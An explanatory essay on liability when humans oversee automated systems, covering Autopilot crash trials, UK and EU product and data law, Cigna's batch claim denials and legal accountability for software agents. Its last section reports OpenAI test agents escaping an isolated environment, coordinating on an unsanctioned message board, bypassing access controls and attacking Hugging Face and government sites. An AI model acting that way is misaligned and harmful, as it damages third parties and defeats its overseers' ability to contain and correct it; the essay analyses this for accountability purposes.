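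Tesla had won earlier trials by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not liable, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Tesla also won a 2023 Los Angeles trial over a non-fatal crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a median on a city street.

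Benavides and Angulo had an advantage as bystanders because they had not chosen Autopilot or ignored its warnings. Their case also included the record of McGee's strikeouts, so we can't tell from a few verdicts which difference mattered most. But who was hurt makes a large legal difference. Suppose a driver and a bystander each suffer $10 million in harm, and a jury assigns 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to the carmaker, as the Florida jury did. The bystander can collect $3.3 million from the carmaker, but in most states the driver collects nothing because he was more than half at fault.

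Marquette notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If juries usually find these drivers mostly at fault, manufacturers will pay nothing for many of the deaths that better monitoring might have prevented. Comparative fault then gives manufacturers too little reason to install better monitoring, even when juries divide the blame accurately.

Settlements also limit what the courts can clarify. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck. A trial would have let a second jury consider how Musk had marketed the system.

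### The British answer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tried to settle in advance who is responsible. It covers cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road and ready to intervene. Before such a car can use its self-driving feature, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives.

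The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for how it drives, including for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends after a set period. The company must ensure that she gets enough notice and that the car can respond safely if she does nothing. This is much fairer than the sudden handover in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues.

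Under a 2018 law, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer compensates the people injured, so they don't have to sue the manufacturer themselves. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

None of this would have applied to McGee, because Autopilot required him to watch the road. The Act moves responsibility to a company only when the car no longer needs an overseer, so a British driver supervising a system like his would still be liable in the ordinary way. The Act helps a little with supervised cars by making it an offence to market them in a way likely to confuse people about whether the cars can drive themselves. The government has said it aims to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

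### The European answer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers supervised systems as well as fully automated ones. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A company can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

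The Directive's treatment of inattention is close to the argument against Tesla. A court assessing whether a product is defective has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which under the preamble includes how a machine's user behaves when not concentrating. A manufacturer will therefore find it hard to argue that it was entitled to assume constant attention, although a system is not necessarily defective because its users lose concentration.

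The Directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida. If a defect and a third party's carelessness both cause the harm, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then seek a contribution from the third party. Using the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would owe Angulo and Benavides's family $129 million rather than $42.57 million. European courts usually award much less for such injuries, though, and the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. A driver who sues over his own injuries can still lose some or all of his compensation if he was careless.

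Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* emphasises a rule that courts must presume a product caused the harm if its complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The claimant still has to show that the product likely caused the harm, and the company can rebut the presumption.

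Employers can also contribute to accidents, for example by putting one tired person in charge of a system that works properly, but the Directive doesn't make them liable just for using the system. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including claims against organisations that failed to monitor a high-risk system as instructed. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against these organisations therefore depend mostly on national law.

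### A duty that people can actually perform

Htin argues that negligence law should stop treating the presence of a human as a sufficient precaution. For example, a hospital might buy an AI because it finds patterns in scans that doctors can't see, and then ask doctors to verify its results. Under the Hand formula, the burden of verifying them is practically infinite. If the law requires a doctor to verify them anyway, she breaches her duty whenever she does her job.

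He proposes giving the duties to those who can perform them. An organisation that deploys an AI would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee the AI without designing the job around what people can do. If an AI caused an unexplained harm, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. The developer and the deploying organisation would both have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures.

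The basic idea is sound, but courts would have to apply it to a particular lapse rather than to oversight in general. Htin describes the Tempe operator's streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement. That is too generous, because her lapse was voluntary. McGee likewise could have left his phone on the floor. A standard that excused everyone whose job was hard to do well for hours would also excuse people who weren't trying to do it.

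A court could ask how many conscientious people in the overseer's position would have caught the failure. If 95 out of 100 would have, the overseer who missed it was probably careless. If only 40 would have, most of the fault lies with whoever relied on the overseer to catch it. Excusing the overseer would then strengthen the case against the organisation, so the victim would still have someone to sue. Courts would need evidence to estimate these numbers, and employers and manufacturers hold most of it, such as Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts.

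Htin's suggestion that following a recognised standard should count as evidence of reasonable care is more worrying, because a company can follow a procedure that doesn't work. For instance, he recommends that judges write down their reasoning before they see an AI's risk score, but a similar procedure didn't help the doctors judging heart sounds. He also wants operators to train for failures, but Skitka's training reduced only one of the two typical errors. His suggestion would, however, give companies a clear target, and he notes that Texas already offers a similar defence.

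A better defence would require the company to show how often its overseers catch real or planted errors under normal working conditions. A hospital could do this more easily than a carmaker, but a carmaker could measure how long drivers look away, how often they ignore warnings, and whether a lockout changes their behaviour.

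## Human review in name only: automated decisions about people

After a car crash, investigators can often work out from the logs what the software did and where the driver was looking. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a blood test usually gets only a letter with a doctor's name at the bottom. The letter implies that the doctor considered the case, but the patient can't tell whether that's true.

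A human review of an automated decision is nominal if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change it. She needs enough time to reach her own answer, and she needs to see facts that could show the decision to be wrong, which usually means more than the decision itself. She must also be able to change it without risking punishment, whatever her job description says. If her manager reverses every change she makes, the review is nominal even when she has enough time and the complete file.

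Missing authority is the easiest of these to overlook. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, uses software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that the company set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that margin is less than five hours. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a British example. In 2020 the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

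A reviewer can also have everything she needs and still approve whatever the system recommends. Police in Durham, England, had the final say over whether a suspect went into custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed a risk score. This looks more like automation bias than nominal review, and it needs a different remedy, because more time or authority may not help a reviewer who already trusts the score.

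The conditions of a review are better evidence of whether it is real or in name only than how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. Disagreement rates won't distinguish the two, because even a careful reviewer seldom objects to a system that is rarely wrong.

### 300,000 denials

The best-known example comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims. Internal documents showed that these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

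Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors over the same period.

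One of the denied claims belonged to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer read his records and decided in his favour seven months after the test.

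Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In the lawsuit over naviHealth's software, the plaintiffs allege that about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that roughly 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800 again. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure isn't the software's error rate. But so few appeals can't make up for a nominal first review.

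ProPublica's reporting also shows that the expense of a real review had protected patients with small bills, and that approving denials in batches removed this protection. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those denials would probably have cost more than they saved.

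### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes most of this. In a public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. A fuller version, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, adds that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through it. The review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

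Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions.

| | ProPublica's reporting | Cigna's position |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.2 seconds per denial on average | The figure is wrong, and written coverage policies let doctors review claims efficiently |
| Information | No patient file | The procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information |
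| Authority | Doctors signed denials in batches; monthly scorecards tracked how fast they cleared cases | Doctors approved a denial if they agreed with it |

The evidence against Cigna is strongest on whether its doctors had enough time and information to review claims. Even by Cigna's own account, they decided from codes and basic claim details, while van Terheyden's appeal depended on facts in his medical records. The evidence is weaker on whether doctors had the authority to refuse to sign. ProPublica does not describe any doctor who refused and suffered for it, although doctors whose speed was scored every month had little encouragement to slow down.

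Cigna may well be right that most of the denials followed its coverage policies. If PxDx only looks up codes in a list, a doctor who looks up the same codes adds almost nothing. It would then be more honest to call the decision automated, but Cigna had promised patients in its plans that a doctor would make it.

### The lawsuit over who decided

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. According to their complaint, Cigna's policies state that a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the software. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading. He found that the plan's wording plainly rules out letting an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button", even if Cigna's interpretation is reviewed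 under the most deferential standard.

At this stage Drozd considered only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so he has not decided what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. The other three could pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans as written, and two of them could also pursue one under California's unfair competition law. A patient might therefore win without proving that Cigna should have paid for the test, since the alleged wrong is that no doctor made the decision.

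This also affects whether patients can sue as a group. Cigna argues that the reasons for a denial differ from one claim to the next, so a court can't try them together. The patients reply that the missing review was the same for everyone. On October 30, 2026, they asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). No ruling has been reported. Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut. The court had earlier set the California trial for November 30, 2027.

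### When a decision counts as automated

In the Cigna case, the plaintiffs rely partly on a promise in their insurance policies. European law gives people a more general right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

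Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could avoid the article by having an employee sign. European regulators therefore don't accept a token review. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, they expect the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and to know enough to take all the relevant information into account. These criteria are close to those in the definition of nominal review, although they only imply the need for time, since nobody can weigh all the relevant data in a second.

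The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way around the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

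The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the Court reasoned, the applicant could get no explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't owe one because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

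The judgment makes it harder for each company to shift responsibility to the other, but it leaves open how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for Article 22 to cover SCHUFA's calculation. The article applies if a bank's employees refuse everyone with a low score, but it may not if they weigh the score against an applicant's income and history. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on lending decisions it doesn't control.

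The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and the government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes the old restrictions on solely automated decisions.

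| Who decides | EU | UK under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Prohibited, apart from the three exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards; stricter limits if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records |
| A person who signs without real involvement | Treated as automated | Treated as automated |
| A person who is meaningfully involved | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

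An organisation benefits most if it can pass off nominal review as meaningful review, because it spends almost nothing on review and avoids the restrictions on automated decisions. Its records show an employee's name next to each decision whether or not the review was meaningful, and the person affected can't see how long the employee spent on it. The incentive is weaker in the UK, where a lender can often automate a decision openly, but a token reviewer could still help the lender avoid having to tell people that the decision was automated and let them contest it.

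To reduce this incentive, the EDPS has suggested that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decision is automated and treat the system as if it were operating by itself. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance rather than a legal interpretation. It would give the organisation a reason to collect evidence of what its reviewers contribute, instead of leaving applicants to show that the review was empty.

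### What the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system in use and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

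For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because Cymek's paired inspectors kept searching thoroughly when they couldn't see each other's marks.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

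The AI Act also covers fewer systems than the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so an insurer with software like PxDx couldn't avoid it by arguing that the software only matches codes. That argument might succeed under the AI Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A patient whose claim was refused using a simple list could then have less protection than one whose claim was refused using a sophisticated model, even if a doctor spent one second on each.

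### Being aware of a bias

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act misplaces the duty concerning automation bias by giving it explicitly only to the provider. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and whether anyone holds the overseer to account, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read a similar duty into the deployer's obligation to supply training and support, but the Act doesn't mention one.

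Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as a notice requirement, adding a paragraph about over-reliance to the manual and doing nothing more. This would probably achieve little, since instructions to verify an aid made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the measures must reduce automation bias. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how to do that.

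Even with better standards, an overseer's bias will be hard to prove. Approving a single wrong result is very weak evidence of bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking the timestamps on decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds per decision would be useful evidence, though it would point to a lack of time at least as much as to bias.

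Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider of a hiring system treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer's overseer may decide that such a small difference isn't unfair. If she approves the list, a court can't easily tell whether she deferred to the system or exercised the judgement the law requires.

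A provider may respond by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject its output. This would protect the provider, but needless rejections would harm the deployer and any applicant whom the system had correctly recommended.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. The available evidence suggested to him that people can't do what these policies require. They follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice and often can't tell one from the other.

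If so, the policies fail to protect people and also make controversial algorithms easier to adopt. An agency that wants to use an algorithm to predict who will commit a crime, for example, can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision, even though this doesn't make the algorithm more accurate or fair. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official, who may have had little control over the outcome. The oversight rule thus creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone before any harm occurs.

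Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Spatola (2026) raises a similar worry in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* about the human-review rules that several American states are introducing. He reports that people in his research came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that measures only how quickly officials clear cases would count this change as a success.

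One reply to Green is that much of the evidence comes from people who had little chance of succeeding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | An advisory group can't alter the algorithm |
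| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the relevant facts about the system and the case | A doctor sees codes but no patient file |
| Self-control | The ability to direct her own actions | She is too exhausted to follow through on a check |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim of preventing the harms she is there to prevent | She wants to clear the queue before the end of her shift |

The first two conditions roughly match authority and information, while too little time can undermine the second and third. The definition of nominal review does not cover fitting intentions. A reviewer could have an hour, the full file and complete authority, and still approve everything because her bonus depends on speed. Most organisations shape such intentions without writing them down. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard, and if it measured only how many cases they had cleared, it would not have rewarded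 them for finding a wrongful denial.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build these requirements into a broader framework. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a qualified person present isn't enough by itself. They also divide oversight into layers. For example, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient, developers look for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the system retrained. This fits the experiment with heart sounds, in which most doctors didn't realise the AI was failing.

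Adding layers also adds people who can assume that someone else will notice a problem. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to give each person explicit tasks, which should help, but a compliance officer can sign reports without reading them just as easily as a doctor can sign denials. They acknowledge that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, and that in some settings effective oversight may be impossible. Green holds a similar view on that point. They disagree mostly about how often an organisation can meet the conditions, and only evidence from real workplaces can settle that.

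### Evidence from real decisions

Some of that evidence is encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

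These workers had information from the call that the software didn't use, and they could act on it. Cigna's doctors reportedly had neither advantage. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in Wisconsin, described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge deciding whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested received an algorithm's risk assessment in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so the trial supports keeping the judge more than adopting the algorithm.

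Neither study compared careful review with nominal review of the same decisions. An insurer could do this by taking a random 1,000 of 300,000 batch denials and having doctors who hadn't seen the first result spend ten minutes on each with the patient's file open. That would take only about 167 hours, and it would estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share of denials that a real review would reverse. If the share were close to zero, the insurer could defend automating the decision openly. If it were 20 percent, about 60,000 people in those two months would have received a denial that a doctor with the file would not have signed.

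## Who answers for software agents nobody is watching

A Cigna doctor who denied a claim without opening the file at least had to sign the denial. A software agent may take thousands of steps, such as writing code, logging into accounts or sending emails, before anyone sees what it has done. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that some agents run in the background for hours with nobody watching.

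### Too many requests, or none

One safeguard is to make the agent ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93 percent of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too, and the high rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But if an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read and understand, checking them takes 50 minutes. With ten agents, it takes more than eight hours. Someone running ten agents can't read every request and still have time for other work.

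Developers call the result approval fatigue. It is partly tiredness and partly the reasonable response to a reliable system that signal detection theory predicts.

Instead of approving each action, users can approve whole categories of action in advance or let other software decide which actions are safe. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible. According to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Reconstructing events afterwards is also hard. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides its task among thousands of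 subagents, so people cannot easily work out who or what decided each step.

Removing the approval step changes which human decisions matter. If a user clicks "approve" and the agent then deletes a database, the provider can say she allowed it. If nobody asked her, the important choices came earlier, when someone decided which accounts the agent could use, what it could do with them and when it had to stop. People usually have time to think about those choices, so fatigue is a much weaker excuse for getting them wrong.

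### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face and enter parts of its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
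| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI discovered its role nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had announced the attack. It then disclosed that role quickly, within a day. For those nine days, nobody could answer for the agents because OpenAI hadn't noticed what they were doing.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR's investigation found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, to read those messages, so no human reviewer could have kept up. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, because somebody there decided how to isolate the agents and what should set off an alarm, and neither decision required reading the messages.

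There may have been warning signs two months before July. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. Soham Mehta, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a congressional panel in October that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had used a software package manager as their message board during a training run between May and July. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI monitored the agents well enough and acted quickly enough once it knew.

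In late September, OpenAI said that its models had also accessed Australian government systems. Dickinson Wright reports that the agents targeted a government website containing health information. It also mentions reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. OpenAI has admitted that its agents bypassed access controls, probed internal systems and spammed other organisations' sites, and says it has notified "dozens of third parties".

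OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of its kind that it had found, and attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That may be accurate, but it describes what the models did, much as the NTSB's probable cause described what Vasquez did. It does not identify who at OpenAI should have contained the models.

Other institutions have since begun to ask who is accountable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and a model it held back for safety reasons. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved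 by a third party. Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own, and in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed both companies for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

These steps make OpenAI more accountable even if it wins every case. A company chooses what to include in a report it publishes, but the FTC decides which questions to ask in a subpoena, and a court can enforce the subpoena.

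### Whose act was it?

Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' negligence, doesn't cover software agents, although it seems to suit them. It applies only when an employee has committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one because a program owes nobody a duty of care. Employers can also sometimes avoid paying by showing that the employee was on business of her own, which lawyers call a frolic.

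American agency law avoids both problems by treating the program as a tool. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, under which a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't claim that its agent was on a frolic, acting for its own purposes rather than the company's. This works well for contracts. Nearly every US state has a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no human reviewed the deal.

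It works badly for crimes that require intent. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not look to the CFAA, as currently written, for these hacks.

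Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", the reports on the OpenAI incident would read like an indictment, complete with a confession. He is probably right, but the substitution adds the intent that is missing from the real case. An employee can intend to break into a computer, and American courts can attribute her intent to her employer. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a tool has no intent to attribute to anyone. A company that replaces employees with agents may therefore become harder to prosecute without becoming any safer.

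Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might. His argument resembles the common-law rule that makes a dog's owner liable without proof of carelessness once he knows the dog is dangerous. But the CFAA seems to require something closer to knowing that an agent is breaking into a particular computer now, not just that agents sometimes break into computers. No court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program causes an intrusion, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

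Kajunju's point is much stronger in a negligence claim, because each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. An employer can be negligent in supervising a worker it has reason to think is dangerous. The same reasoning would cover a company that gives a software agent too many permissions or ignores its alarms. The claim doesn't depend on what the agent intended or whether it counts as an employee. Negligence is also the doctrine that deals most directly with inattention, because the test is what the company should have been watching.

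Negligence law still leaves some victims without compensation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if even reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose a company isolates its agents as well as anyone knows how to, but one still escapes and damages a stranger's records. The company was not negligent, so the stranger bears the loss, although only the company stood to gain from running the agent.

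California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Senate Judiciary Committee). *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, similarly argues that autonomy shouldn't by itself create a responsibility gap (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026). But defendants in California can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else, such as the customer, was more at fault.

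### Customers who could have checked

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site. A Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is less accurate than another.

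A German court considered a similar argument in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. Google argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

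Google's defence would have made every user responsible for checking its summaries. People usually search because they don't know the answer, so checking a summary properly means doing the search it was supposed to save them. The experiments on automation bias suggest that few would do this.

Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. Even a tenth of that estimate would be far more than users could be expected to catch, though most of the errors are harmless.

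Both rulings concern what a company's software told people. Schneier wants the law to go further and treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company would answer for its software as it does for its staff. This would give the victim an obvious party to sue. It would help less in deciding how the deployer and the provider should share the cost, which companies often settle by contract.

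Suppose a small web-design firm leaves an agent running overnight. The agent finds a password for another company's system, logs in and deletes records, which costs that company $1 million. A court finds the agent's provider 60 percent at fault, because it knew that the agent used passwords it found, and the firm 40 percent at fault, because it had given the agent unrestricted internet access. The provider would owe $600,000 and the firm $400,000.

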